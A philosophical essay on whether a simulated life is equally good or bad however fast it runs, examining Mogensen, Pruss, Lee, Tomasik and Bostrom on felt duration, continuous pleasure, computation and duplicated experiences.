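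Lee gives a reason to doubt that the runs must be equally good or bad. Some anaesthetics are said to stop patients from remembering pain rather than from feeling it. People find this disturbing because the pain still happens. A patient about to receive such a drug would also have good reason to hope for a short operation. If unremembered pain can be bad, and a longer stretch of it is worse, the lack of memory in Mogensen's case does not make the two pains equally bad.

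Believers in felt duration have a further reason to accept that the longer pain is worse. If the mind runs at an ordinary speed in both cases, adding up felt time moment by moment makes the two-second pain twice as bad. To defend the indistinguishability principle by insisting that the two pains are equally bad, they would have to give up the view that the principle was meant to support.

### Stricter ways of matching

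A more promising response is to allow fewer pairings. Requiring paired moments to come in the same order would not rule out the counterexample, because f(t) = 2t preserves order. A stricter rule would require the time between any two moments to feel as long as the time between the moments they are paired with. This would rule out the counterexample, which pairs the first half-second of the shorter pain with a whole second of the longer one. But it would also match moments by felt time, which the neutral test was designed to avoid.

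Mogensen specifies that the pain is continuous. If experience instead came in frames of 50 milliseconds, the one-second pain would have 20 frames and the two-second pain would have 40, so the frames could not be paired one to one. The principle would then no longer imply that the two pains are equally bad. It could still apply to Simone's copies if every run had the same number of frames.

This response works only if frames cannot be stretched. Suppose a pain consists of a single frame, which lasts one second in one case and two seconds in the other. The two frames can be paired, so the original problem returns. But if all frames have the same length by the clock, an hour-long run cannot contain as many of them as a run that takes decades, unless the slow run has longer gaps between frames. Mogensen also thinks that continuous consciousness is possible even if human experience is not continuous.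 If he is right, a principle about all possible experiences must give the right answer for continuous minds too.

A defender could instead match the steps of the process that produces the experience. Each stage of a simulated life corresponds to a stage of Simone's recorded brain activity. If each stage can be matched only with its corresponding stage, the matching is fixed without using clock time or felt time, and Simone and her copies still pass.

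Whether the one-second and two-second pains pass this stricter test depends on how the longer pain is produced. Suppose the memoryless mind's machinery goes through 100 cycles to produce one second of pain. If the two-second pain takes 200 cycles, the cycles cannot be paired one to one, and the defender can agree that it is worse. If it takes the same 100 cycles at half the speed, the pains match, and the defender will say they are equally bad. Most readers probably imagine 200 cycles, because a mind that is in pain for longer would normally go through more cycles. Mogensen's description does not mention the machinery, so the judgement that two seconds must be worse may depend partly on what the reader assumes about it.

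*Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again* (Pruss 2020) describes a simple model of how pain could depend on steps in this way. The brain contains something like a computer's clock, which ticks whenever an electrical signal drops from a high voltage to a low one. Pruss suggests that a tick, together with some further state that is not painful by itself, makes up one pain, and that the number of such pains is what matters. Slowing the brain stretches each tick but leaves the number of ticks the same. Pruss also considers a simpler idea, that a person feels pleasure or pain only during ticks, but slowing the brain would then still prolong the feeling, because ticks last longer in a slowed-down brain.

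On this model, nobody is ever in pain at an instant, because a drop in voltage cannot happen at an instant. The model is therefore incompatible with Mogensen's counterexample, which relies on describing a mind as in pain at every moment from 0 to 2. Pruss calls it a toy model, and offers it because he can think of no other way out of his paradox. It is at least coherent, and it allows two seconds of pain to be worse than one even if slowing a pain down does not make it worse.

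The subject may be unable to detect the steps used to match two runs. The memoryless mind could not know at any moment whether its pain would take 100 cycles or 200. If the extra cycles make the pain worse, then two pains can differ in badness even though their subject cannot tell them apart at any pair of matched moments, which the indistinguishability principle was supposed to rule out. A defender who appeals to steps has given up the claim that only differences the subject can detect matter, and relies instead on the idea that the same process must always have the same value.

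Another possible response is to reject the focus on single moments. The philosopher Ian Phillips denies that someone aware of a duration must be aware of it at some one moment. If he is right, the memoryless mind might be aware of its pain's duration over the course of the pain, though not at any single moment. It might then be able to tell the two pains apart. This is less plausible for long pains than for short ones because, as Lee notes, the parts of an experience may be unified only over fairly short periods.

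Even for short pains, the response weakens the argument for the first premise, which relied on each moment of a copy's life being just like the matching moment of Simone's. If a person can be aware of a duration that no single moment reveals, a fast run and a slow run may match at every moment and still feel different from the inside. A defender of the premise would also have to show that the two runs seem equally long, and comparing them one pair of moments at a time could not show that.

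### Does the counterexample carry over to a whole life?

Simone's life is full of memory and change, while the mind in the counterexample has neither. Lee gives an example of matching that is closer to Simone's situation. Two viewers have experiences that run at different rates. One watches a film in two hours, and the other watches an accelerated version in one. The faster viewer's experience after t minutes could be just like the slower viewer's after 2t minutes.

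The film's content severely limits how the experiences of watching it can be matched. A car chase has to be paired with the same car chase, because pairing it with a love scene would make the difference obvious. A uniform pain imposes no such limits. A defender might therefore restrict the principle to experiences that vary enough to determine which moments match. The restricted principle would still cover Simone's case but not Mogensen's counterexample.

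A small change to the counterexample suggests that variety is not enough. Suppose that the memoryless mind also hears a faint tone that rises by a semitone over its whole existence, which lasts one second in one case and two in the other. The tone rises so slowly that it seems steady within the few milliseconds the mind can experience at once. Each pitch occurs once in each experience, so f(t) = 2t is now the only pairing that works. The mind still cannot tell any moment from its partner, and two seconds of pain still seem worse than one.

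Memory makes more of a difference. A mind with an ordinary memory could tell the two cases apart, because towards the end of the longer pain it would remember having been in pain for more than a second. To keep the experiences indistinguishable, we would have to give it false memories or slow its memory down along with everything else, and slowing everything down gives us the same kind of case as Simone and a slow copy. So a principle restricted to minds with accurate memories and varied experiences would apply to little besides minds that differ only in speed. It might well be true, but it would nearly restate the equal-value claim, so it could not give that claim much independent support.

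The counterexample does not refute the equal-value claim either, because on the felt-duration view, stretching out Simone's whole life is relevantly different from leaving the memoryless mind in pain for another second. The memoryless mind runs at an ordinary speed and feels an extra second of pain. When Simone's copy runs at half speed, the felt duration of her pain does not change. Someone can therefore accept Mogensen's judgement about the two-second pain, reject the indistinguishability principle, and still believe that every run of Simone's life is equally good or bad for her. But they will need a reason other than her inability to tell the runs apart.

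## Is the equal-value claim consistent with what we say about unchanging experiences?

The equal-value claim needs an argument even if it seems obvious, because Alexander Pruss found that it conflicts with other claims about pleasure that look just as obvious, at least if a pleasure can be continuous. His case involves an experience that never changes, as does the case of the memoryless mind that is in pain for one second or for two. But those two pains differ in clock length and not in speed, while Pruss compares lives that take the same clock time at different speeds, so his case tests the equal-value claim itself.

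### Alice, Bob and Chuck

In *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, Pruss imagines three people who come into existence at one o'clock. Alice lives for one hour and feels a continuous, unchanging pleasure throughout. Bob lives for two hours. His first hour is exactly like Alice's, and in his second hour he has the same experiences again. Chuck has the same stream of experiences as Bob but at twice the speed, so his life ends at two o'clock.

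Pruss proposes four axioms about the hedonic value of a life, which is how good or bad its pleasures and pains make it:

1. Two lives with the same inner stream of experiences have the same hedonic value, even if one runs faster than the other.
2. Two lives that occupy the same period of clock time have the same hedonic value if both people feel the same pleasure or pain at every moment.
3. If one life is equal in value to another, and that life is equal to a third, then the first and third are equal.
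4. It is better to have the same pleasant experience twice than to have it once.

Axiom 1 is essentially the equal-value claim. We will call axiom 2 the matching axiom and axiom 4 the repetition axiom. The repetition axiom allows for people getting tired of pleasures because, as Pruss points out, someone who is bored the second time is not having the same experience.

The contradiction comes from comparing the three people at matched times. Chuck goes through Bob's stream at double speed, so after 15 minutes he is in the state that Bob reaches after 30, and his pleasure at 1:15 is the same as Bob's at 1:30. At 1:30 Bob is still in his first hour, so his pleasure is the same as Alice's at that time. Since neither Alice's pleasure nor Chuck's ever changes, they feel the same pleasure at every moment between one and two o'clock.

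The matching axiom implies that Alice's life is as good as Chuck's, and the equal-value claim implies that Chuck's is as good as Bob's, so Alice's life is as good as Bob's. But the repetition axiom implies that Bob's life is better, because he has Alice's pleasant hour twice.

Neither of the two ways of adding up pleasure leads to this contradiction. Suppose that Chuck's rate of felt time is 2 and that everyone's pleasure has an intensity of 1:

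| | Alice | Bob | Chuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over clock time, in hours | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total over felt time, in hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On the objective-duration view, Chuck's life is half as good as Bob's, so the equal-value claim is false. On the felt-duration view, Chuck's life is twice as good as Alice's, so the matching axiom is false. The equal-value claim is therefore consistent with the repetition axiom. But anyone who accepts both must explain how Chuck's hour can be better than Alice's even though it is no better at any moment.

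### What would it cost to give up an axiom?

Giving up the equal-value claim means accepting that people could gain or lose a great deal without being able to notice. In one of Pruss's examples, the video game Asteroids runs at half speed and a drug slows the player's brain to match, so the player notices no difference. On the objective-duration view, the slowdown makes the game twice as good. Similarly, a hotel that could slow its guests and everything around them to half speed would double the value of their weekend, even though they would go home with the same memories as without the slowdown.

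The commenter IanS doubted whether anyone could have the same experiences at twice the speed, at least if they depend on the outside world. A record played too fast sounds very different, but that is because the listener's brain has not sped up too. In a simulation like Simone's, the music and the listener can speed up together.

The matching axiom looks less secure in another of Pruss's cases. *A puzzle about pain and time* (Pruss, 2016) describes Jim and Sally, who both live from 2000 to 2040, though Jim's life runs twice as fast. Each has a constant headache of the same intensity from 2010 to 2015, so they are in pain at the same moments, and their pains feel exactly alike. Pruss still finds it clear that Jim's life is worse, because he has ten subjective years of pain and Sally has five.

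Another commenter, Heath White, objected that the description contradicts itself, because Jim's pain can't be exactly like Sally's if he fits twice as much felt pain into each second. Pruss replied that the two pains are alike at every instant. Both points can be right if the amount of pain in a second depends on more than how the pain feels at each instant. Anyone who rejects the matching axiom has to say what else it depends on.

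Pruss suggests that either drugs or special relativity could make Jim's life run faster, but only the drug version is a good test. As IanS noted, if relativity explains the difference, Jim's pain lasts ten years by his own clock and Sally's lasts five by hers. The objective-duration view then also implies that Jim suffers more.

Few people would want to give up the repetition axiom. An hour of unchanging pleasure consists of the same half-hour twice, and each half-hour consists of the same quarter-hour twice. If repeating an experience adds nothing, then an hour of such pleasure is no better than a minute or a second of it. Likewise, a doctor would have no reason to end a constant agony sooner, apart from its side effects.

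IanS thought that different judges might accept different axioms. People looking back on their own lives would use their internal clocks and so reject the matching axiom. Outside observers who know nothing of those clocks would accept it and reject the repetition axiom. But observers who go by clock time would still think Bob's two hours of pleasure are better than Alice's one. They would reject the equal-value claim instead, because they would rate Chuck's life below Bob's.

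Someone could also deny that if one life is equal in value to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is equal in value to the third. But that would rule out giving each life a single total, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to add up pleasure by clock time or felt time.

### What if pleasure comes in pieces?

Pruss keeps all four axioms and rejects the story's assumption that pleasure can be continuous. He concludes that any pleasure that lasts for a while must consist of a finite number of pieces. Each piece might be instantaneous, or it might take up some time without having shorter pleasures as parts.

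Suppose the pieces are instantaneous and a mind running at ordinary speed has 20 of them per second. Alice has 72,000 pieces in her one hour, Bob has 144,000 in his two hours, and Chuck has 144,000 in one hour. Even if Chuck and Alice have their first piece at the same instant, every other piece of his comes when she is feeling nothing. They no longer feel the same pleasure at every moment, so the matching axiom doesn't apply to them. If we count pieces, Chuck's life is as good as Bob's and twice as good as Alice's, and all four axioms are true.

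We would have to count the pieces, because instants have no length and any number of them would add up to zero clock time. It is also unclear how a brain could produce an instantaneous pleasure, since even the ticks in Pruss's later model take some time.

Suppose that each of Alice's pieces lasts 50 milliseconds and each of Chuck's lasts 25, with no gaps between pieces. At every moment of the hour, both are partway through a piece of the same pleasure. If that means they are both feeling pleasure at that moment, the matching axiom applies again and the contradiction returns. To avoid it, Pruss must also claim that a pleasure belongs only to the whole interval that a piece takes up, and not to any moment within it.

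He had already listed this idea in the puzzle about Jim and Sally, comparing it to the idea that nothing moves at a single instant, and he adopted it in 2020. He admits that it will bother presentists, who believe that only the present exists. Believing that the mind is not physical doesn't avoid the problem either, because, as Pruss notes, a non-physical stream of experience could also speed up or slow down.

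Putting gaps between the pieces does little to avoid the contradiction. Suppose Alice alternates between 40 milliseconds of pleasure and 10 of nothing, while Chuck alternates between 20 and 5. Chuck sometimes feels pleasure when Alice does not, so the matching axiom doesn't apply. But both feel pleasure for 48 minutes of the hour. A slightly different axiom would say that two lives are equally good if they contain the same pleasure for the same total time within the same period. This axiom seems about as plausible as the original, and it brings the contradiction back.

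So Pruss has to assume both that pleasure comes in pieces and that a piece is worth the same however long it lasts. Someone who thinks objective duration matters can accept the first assumption but value each piece by its clock length. If there are no gaps between pieces, Chuck's 144,000 pieces of 25 milliseconds then add up to one hour, just like Alice's 72,000 pieces of 50 milliseconds. Saying that Chuck's short pieces are worth as much as Bob's long ones applies the equal-value claim to single pieces, so the existence of pieces can't justify that claim.

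Continuous minds, which Mogensen thinks are possible, raise another problem for counting experiences. He sees three ways to count the experiences in a continuous minute of pain, and thinks each leads to absurd comparisons. There might be no number of them, which would leave nothing to compare. There might be uncountably many, but then a second of pain would contain as many as an hour. Or each unbroken period of consciousness might count as a single experience. In that case, if a continuous mind were conscious only while in pain, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

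Pruss can reply that his argument shows that continuous pleasure is impossible. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four axioms about value. It applies to every possible mind, so evidence that human perception comes in frames could not establish it. Someone who can easily imagine a continuous pleasure may instead take the contradiction as a reason to doubt one of the axioms.

### An hour of pain in a faster brain

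If pleasure can be continuous, anyone who accepts both the equal-value claim and the repetition axiom has to reject the matching axiom. Geoffrey Lee thinks the matching axiom already conflicts with common sense, but argues that it is very hard to say what makes it false. Lee's paper is an archived draft from April 2013. Lee later wrote a chapter, *Making sense of subjective time*, for a Routledge handbook, so the draft may not give Lee's latest view.

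The argument in the draft begins with a choice between an ordinary hour of pain and an equally intense hour in a brain running at twice its normal speed. Lee thinks common sense favours the ordinary hour. The person who has the ordinary hour is like Alice, and the person with the faster brain is like Chuck. Lee adds that we have a reason to prefer a subjectively shorter pain even when it lasts much longer by the clock.

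Lee also describes two people, Quickly and Slowly, whose normal experience of time differs. Quickly experiences a two-second sound the way Slowly experiences a one-second sound, and the same goes for other lengths of time and for rates of change. The names describe how fast the world seems to go by. Slowly may well have the faster internal clock, since outside events seem slow to someone whose own processes run fast. Neither is necessarily misperceiving anything, but five minutes of pain may seem longer to Slowly than to Quickly.

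One natural explanation is that each stretch of experience has a built-in felt length. Lee calls such a measure a phenomenal metric. It would be part of what an experience is like, belong to whole stretches of experience rather than to moments, and measure, at least roughly, how long those stretches feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* uses seconds* for felt length and seconds for clock length. For someone waiting for a pan to boil, a minute on the clock may contain more than 60 seconds*.

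Lee argues that there is no phenomenal metric. If there were one, believers in felt duration could say that Alice's hour contained 3,600 seconds* of pleasure and Chuck's contained 7,200. Chuck's life would then be better than Alice's because of how it felt, even though no single moment of it felt better.

### Does a stretch of pain have a felt length of its own?

One of Lee's arguments comes from illusions about time. When people see a series of identical images with one different image among them, each shown for the same length of time, the different one seems to last longer. If their whole stream of experience had stretched, everything else they experienced during that image should have seemed longer too. Lee cites experiments by Pariyadath and Eagleman in which an odd sound did not make a flickering light seem to flicker more slowly.

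A defender of the metric could say that each sense has its own metric, though Lee asks how many separate metrics this would require. The experiments also have little bearing on Chuck, because they concern brief illusions in brains that run at ordinary speed, whereas everything in Chuck's mind speeds up together.

Lee's main argument depends on how experience is organised in time. Suppose someone hears one note and then another. On the extensional view, which the philosopher Barry Dainton defends, the experience unfolds along with the notes. One part of it is an experience of the first note, and a later part is an experience of the second. On the atomic view, which Lee prefers, the listener experiences both notes at once but experiences one as earlier. This experience is not made up of shorter experiences that occur one after the other. A stream of consciousness is then a series of such experiences,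 which Lee calls atoms.

The extensional view allows for a phenomenal metric, because a stretch of experience can have features that its moments lack, and felt length could be one of them. On the atomic view, only the atoms feel like anything in their own right. An atom may present a sound as long or short, but a five-minute series of atoms has no feeling of its own that could make it seem long.

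Unlike Pruss's pieces, Lee's atoms can overlap in time and form a kind of continuum, so there may be no finite number of them to count. Lee considers whether a defender could rebuild the metric from the number of atoms, or the amount of information, that a person experiences per second. Lee concludes that this density can at most help to cause a sense of duration, not constitute it. A mind could have densely packed experiences but no working mechanism for keeping track of time, and then the density would not make anything feel long. Closing one's eyes also greatly reduces the flow of information without making time seem to speed up.

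The case for the atomic view rests mainly on theories about the brain. In scientific models of how we detect motion or duration, the brain combines signals spread out over time into a representation of the whole sequence at once. Lee thinks experiences of time come from those combined representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) contrasts this approach with that of Dainton, who relies on introspection and thinks it may show where the science needs revising.

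In *The significance of temporal experience*, Phillips reports that the philosopher Oliver Rashbrook-Cooper puts the dispute another way. Extensionalists hold that the timing of an experience helps to explain how we perceive time, which atomists deny. The two notes also pose a difficulty for the atomic view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a listener who simply heard both at once would hear a chord, so the experience must somehow present the earlier note as past.

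Even if the extensional view is right, it doesn't follow that Chuck's hour has a greater felt length than Alice's. Phillips holds that experience visibly shares temporal properties with the things we experience. If that meant an experience of a one-second sound must last one second by the clock, Chuck could not have Bob's experiences in half the time. Someone who believes in felt duration needs a version of the extensional view on which felt length can differ from clock length, and Lee allows that there could be one.

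### Why two matching pains might not differ

If the atomic view is right, the judgement about the faster brain leads to a paradox. Suppose Quickly and Slowly each feel pain of the same constant intensity for five minutes. On the atomic view, how a pain feels over time depends entirely on how it feels from moment to moment. So the two pains themselves seem no different, although common sense suggests that Slowly suffers more.

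The paradox remains even if the atoms have some length. Lee imagines replacing each instant of the two pains with an atom that lasts a millisecond and overlaps with its neighbours, and the two series of atoms still match perfectly. *The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a related warning that the intuition in favour of subjective time is hard to tell apart from a delusion if we look for value one moment at a time.

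The rest of their minds could still differ. Slowly might have more thoughts during the five minutes and might feel, on reflection, that the pain had gone on for longer. But these differences concern how the pain relates to other mental states. Lee concludes that a long stretch of experience has a felt length only through such relations. On this retrospective view, the felt length of a pain is roughly how long it seems to have lasted when the person looks back on it, which they can do even while the pain continues.

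Lee admits that the view has awkward consequences. Suppose a doctor offers to interfere with a patient's mind just after a painful session, before the patient can reflect, so that the pain will seem to have been very short. The offer hardly makes the session more attractive, but it should be very valuable if felt length is what makes a pain worse and felt length is only how long the pain later seems.

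The retrospective view also fails to give each pain a single felt length. An hour of pain might seem endless just after it stops and short a few minutes later. If a pain were so disorienting that the sufferer had no idea how long it lasted, it would have no felt length at all. Lee accepts both consequences. According to Lee, people bring to their experience the very natural assumption that an hour of pain differs in itself from five minutes of pain, and introspection does not reveal this difference.

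A third worry is that if the same five minutes seem longer to Slowly than to Quickly, and neither is mistaken, their impressions must be about some fact. Lee has a better answer to this worry. He suggests that the fact is a relation between the pain's clock length and something in the person, such as the speed of the neural processes that keep track of time. Prosser describes a similar relation in *Replies to Deng, Lee, and Skow*. A minute may play the same role in an ordinary person's life as two minutes play in the life of someone whose internal processes run at half the speed.

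Believers in felt duration would need a further argument to replace the phenomenal metric with this relation. Multiplying the clock length of Chuck's life by his processing speed gives two hours, and nobody has to look back on his life to work that out. But Prosser says that people can stand in such relations to time without having any particular experience. For example, a student may have too little time to prepare for an exam without knowing that there is one. So the relation would measure how much processing accompanies Chuck's pleasure, which doesn't by itself show that the pleasure is better for him.

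### What is left to add up?

Without a phenomenal metric, the felt-duration formula has no r(t) to multiply by, and using retrospective impressions instead would give the same pain several totals or none. Lee thinks people's preferences between the two hour-long sessions may then have no good basis and perhaps should change. The problem is most serious for hedonists, whose theory might not be well defined. But almost every theory of what matters gives some weight to the amount of pleasure and pain in an outcome, so almost all of them would need rethinking.

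Lee's reasoning is a problem for more than the felt-duration view. In Lee's view, clock length isn't part of how a pain feels either, so five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain, had by the same person at the same speed, feel the same in themselves. By the same reasoning, Alice's, Bob's and Chuck's pleasures in Pruss's story all feel the same in themselves. If a life's hedonic value depended only on how its experiences feel in themselves, the three lives would be equally good. The equal-value claim and the matching axiom would then both be true, but the repetition axiom would be false.

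Lee does not claim that two hours of agony are no worse than one. Someone who accepts the atomic view can still say that the longer agony is worse because there is more of it, not because of how it feels. The obvious way to measure the amount is by clock time, and the formula for adding up pain over clock time still works without a phenomenal metric. But that formula makes Chuck's life only half as good as Bob's. To make the two lives equal without a phenomenal metric, we would have to count something else that stays the same when a mind speeds up, such as the steps of the computation that produces the experience.

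## Does running the same computation guarantee the same value?

Every run of Simone's simulation carries out the same computation, and some people think this is enough to make the runs equally good or bad for the people in them. Mogensen treats the shared computation as a second argument for the equal-value claim. This argument does not depend on whether the copies can tell their runs apart. The case of the memoryless mind need not count against it, because two seconds of pain would normally take more computation than one.

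### A program with no clock in it

The argument relies on the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. The machine has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Its configuration at any point consists of the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. The rules fix the next configuration given the present one. If F stands for the rules and c₀ for the starting configuration, the whole computation is the sequence:

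c₀, c₁ = F(c₀), c₂ = F(c₁), …

Suppose the tape holds a row of nineteen 1s followed by blanks, and the head starts on the first 1. Whenever the head reads a 1, it erases it and moves one square to the right. When it reads a blank, the machine stops. The machine therefore erases a 1 at each of its first nineteen steps and stops at the twentieth. Here is the same program on two computers:

| | One step per second | 1,000 steps per second |
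|---|---|---|
| After step 10 | Nine 1s left | Nine 1s left |
| After step 20 | Tape blank, machine stopped | Tape blank, machine stopped |
| Time to finish | 20 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The last row does not follow from the program, because the numbers attached to the configurations give only their order. Weiskopf (2004) points out in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that it makes no sense to ask how long a Turing machine spent in state 209.

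If a mind is a computation of this kind, it seems that how long the steps take can't affect anything about the mind, including how its pains feel and therefore its phenomenal welfare.

In the essay *Which computations do I care about*, Tomasik thinks that a mechanical device performing one operation every million years could be conscious if it ran the right algorithm. If a pain took only 20 steps, which is unrealistically few, the device would need 20 million years to produce it. If the pain continued between steps, it would be about 630 trillion times as bad on the objective-duration view as the same pain produced in one second. Anyone who finds that absurd has a motive to look for a theory on which only the steps matter.

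### What the model leaves out

Mogensen replies that the argument "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of abstract models of computation. The Turing machine model leaves out the time that real computers and brains take over each step, but that doesn't show that the time makes no difference to the mind. Similarly, an underground map may show only the order of the stations, but the distances between them still matter to someone who has to walk.

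In this reply, Mogensen assumes only that conscious experience unfolds in time, so that a model without time is presumably an incomplete account of it. He need not deny that computers could be conscious, or rely on Phillips's controversial view that an experience must have the temporal properties it represents.

In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini defend the theory but say that it still needs to be made compatible with consciousness and with the mind's dynamical aspects.

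### The dispute over time in cognitive science

The reply draws on an older debate about how to explain thinking. In 1995 Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that cognitive processes unfold in real time, so an adequate theory must describe how they unfold as well as which ones occur. They preferred to treat the mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations.

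Weiskopf describes a well-known example from Scott Kelso's work. People wag their index fingers in time with a metronome. At low speeds they can keep the fingers either in phase or in opposite phases, but above a certain speed one pattern suddenly becomes strongly preferred. Kelso's model explains the switch by the movement's frequency, without any internal program that represents the frequency and triggers a change.

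Van Gelder and Port thought it "futile" to add time to an essentially timeless model. Mogensen cites Andy Clark, Weiskopf and Gualtiero Piccinini as defenders of the opposite view. Weiskopf proposes keeping the computational model and adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation. For example, if each step of a 20-step process takes 50 milliseconds, the whole process should take a second.

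Critics object that theorists can choose these times to fit whatever results they already have. Weiskopf answers that the same operations presumably occur in other tasks, so a time that fits one experiment may not fit another. Measurements of neurons could narrow the choice further. A leading dynamical model of decision-making, by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, also contains an adjustable time, which they set by fitting their data. It represents how long a person takes to compare one pair of possible consequences.

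If Weiskopf is right, someone can believe that the mind is a computation without believing that time is irrelevant to it, which supports Mogensen's reply. But the debate gives much less support to the idea that a mind's overall speed affects its welfare. A listener has to make sense of one sentence before the next arrives, and a tennis player has to reach the ball before it has gone past. Both tasks depend on the person's speed relative to outside events. Simone's relative speed doesn't change, because her simulation speeds up the sentences and the tennis balls along with her.

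Even the equations that van Gelder and Port favour allow the same process to run at different speeds. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and suppose it changes according to the equation:

dx/dt = f(x)

A version that runs k times as fast from the same starting state obeys:

dy/dt = k · f(y), so that y(t) = x(kt)

The fast system passes through exactly the same states in the same order. Unlike the Turing machine model, the equation includes the speed, k. But that doesn't show that speed makes anyone better or worse off.

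Weiskopf reports a view that gives defenders of the equal-value claim some help. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn holds that the duration of a mental process is a property of the physical machinery that carries it out, like that machinery's chemistry. Even if every possible brain and computer took the same time to divide 256 by 16, taking that long would not be part of what it is to do the division. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, so a defender can ask why it should depend on how fast the mind runs.

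But Pylyshyn's claim is about types of mental event. Weiskopf notes that on the same view, each particular event has a location and a duration. Only particular migraines, not migraine as a type of experience, last for a time and hurt people, so Pylyshyn's claim does not settle whether a longer migraine is worse.

### Two brains and no computers

Michael St. Jules, the commenter who proposed two identical brains running at different speeds, was trying to save the argument from computation without relying on the computational theory. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the time between a neuron's firings is half as long. St. Jules thought computational theories were just one class of theories that would value the two brains equally.

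Mogensen answered that his objection doesn't depend on mental states being computational. Someone might describe mental processing as a sequence of states, without saying how long each one lasts, and infer that duration is irrelevant. That inference relies on the description having left duration out.

St. Jules accepted that the objection was more general than he had thought, but asked why a timeless model has to be incomplete. He wanted an example of something important about consciousness that such a model could not account for, and he did not consider it important that experiences take time. Mogensen had only that fact in mind, but he thought it was clearly important for explaining consciousness as an empirical phenomenon. He agreed that people might doubt whether clock time matters ethically.

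A timeless model seems to leave something unexplained. A list of brain states in the right order could not explain why a patient's migraine lasted four hours instead of two. But a scientist could fill this gap by adding the speed at which the brain passes through the states, without changing the experiences on the list. St. Jules can accept that addition and still think that speed has no effect on the patient's welfare.

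The model's omission of speed isn't evidence that speed matters, either. A computational model of a migraine also leaves out the city where it happens, and nobody thinks the city makes a migraine worse. Length seems different because people normally judge longer migraines to be worse. But in an ordinary brain, a longer migraine also involves more neural activity, so ordinary cases can't show whether the extra time or the extra activity makes it worse.

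Mogensen's objection leaves open whether the equal-value claim is true, as he conceded to St. Jules. But he suggested that the rest of his paper could be read as arguing that there seems to be no better reason to believe it. The example of the two brains illustrates the claim vividly without relying on a disputed theory of mind, but it does not provide a better reason, because someone who doubts the claim about Simone's copies can also doubt it about the brains.

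### Which steps should we count?

If activity makes a longer pain worse, we could measure pain by the number of steps in the computation that produces it. This is a natural way to develop Tomasik's remark that the steps of a happiness algorithm matter equally however quickly they run. If vᵢ is the amount of pain that step i contributes, and the computation has n steps, then:

total badness = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

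The formula doesn't include speed, so all of Simone's runs have the same total. It also explains why two seconds of pain are usually worse than one, since they usually take twice as many steps. The argument from the Turing machine didn't explain this.

The difficulty is that the number of steps depends on how programmers choose to write the simulation. Tomasik's essay *Which computations do I care about* describes a program that stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in a person's body. The program moves time forward by a small step, calculates the new positions and replaces the old list. A programmer can make the time steps larger or smaller. Suppose that two versions are both accurate enough to produce exactly the same second of pain:

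| Simulated time per step | Steps in one simulated second | Processing speed | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 10,000 steps per second | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10,000 | 100,000 steps per second | 0.1 seconds |

The two pains last equally long by the clock and feel exactly alike, so they are equally bad on both the objective-duration view and the felt-duration view. But if we count steps, the pain in the second version is ten times worse, merely because a programmer wanted a more precise calculation. Counting steps raises the same problem for the erasing machine, since a machine that could read and erase two squares at once would clear the same tape in ten steps instead of twenty.

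A defender could say that these are the wrong steps to count. Smaller time steps do not make Simone's simulated neurons fire more often, so both versions have the same number of firings. The defender could instead count steps in what Pylyshyn calls the functional architecture, the basic operations that thinking uses but cannot alter. Either choice gives one level of description a special status, so the defender has to explain why pain depends on the number of events at that level rather than the number of chemical reactions below it or whole thoughts above it.

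In a 2016 update to the essay, Tomasik asks how detailed a simulation has to be to count as an instance of someone's mind. It might have to include the quantum mechanics of atoms, or a small model of the brain's general behaviour might be enough. Anyone who adds up steps has to answer a similar question, because the total depends on the level of detail.

Brains may not have a single series of steps. In 2013 Tomasik looked for evidence of something like the clock signal that coordinates a computer's operations. In one study he found, recordings from 274 cells deep in the cerebellum of monkeys showed no clocklike rhythm. Tomasik could not judge how relevant this was, and the rest of the brain might work differently. But if brains have no common clock, Simone's original life would have no obvious number of steps until we decided which events to count.

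None of this creates a difference between Simone's copies, because they all run the same program and so have the same number of steps at every level of description. The equal-value claim could therefore be true even if step counting is a poor measure of pain. But step counting was supposed to explain what makes a pain bad in general, and a measure that works only for comparing runs of one program cannot do that.

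### Does a second run add anything?

The argument from computation also leaves it unclear what happens when someone runs the same simulation twice. If only the type of computation matters, a second run adds nothing, because that computation has already taken place. Once somebody had run a simulation of agony, running it a million more times would then be harmless.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) also considers whether two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences, one for each brain, or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication mainly from what each view implies.

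Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so there would be no hedonistic objection to making it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought cosmological evidence suggested. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever anybody did. On Unification, nobody could ever cause pain, because the same pain would exist anyway.

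Unification also makes it hard to learn from observation in such a universe. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Somewhere, a few unlucky observers with faulty instruments will get 3.1 degrees. We can normally dismiss the possibility that we are among them because far more observers get the right answer. But on Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many people seem to have it, so the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

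Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece. By the end, each brain's matter was on the other side of the operating table, but no one had seemed to move across at any point. Zuboff concluded that the person must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there can be two identical streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about which person is where.

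The argument from computation is that time is irrelevant because a Turing machine's table of rules doesn't specify how long a run takes. The table also doesn't specify how many runs there are, so the same reasoning would imply that a second run of agony adds nothing. If Duplication is true, that conclusion is wrong, and someone who thinks that every run counts needs another reason for ignoring a run's length.

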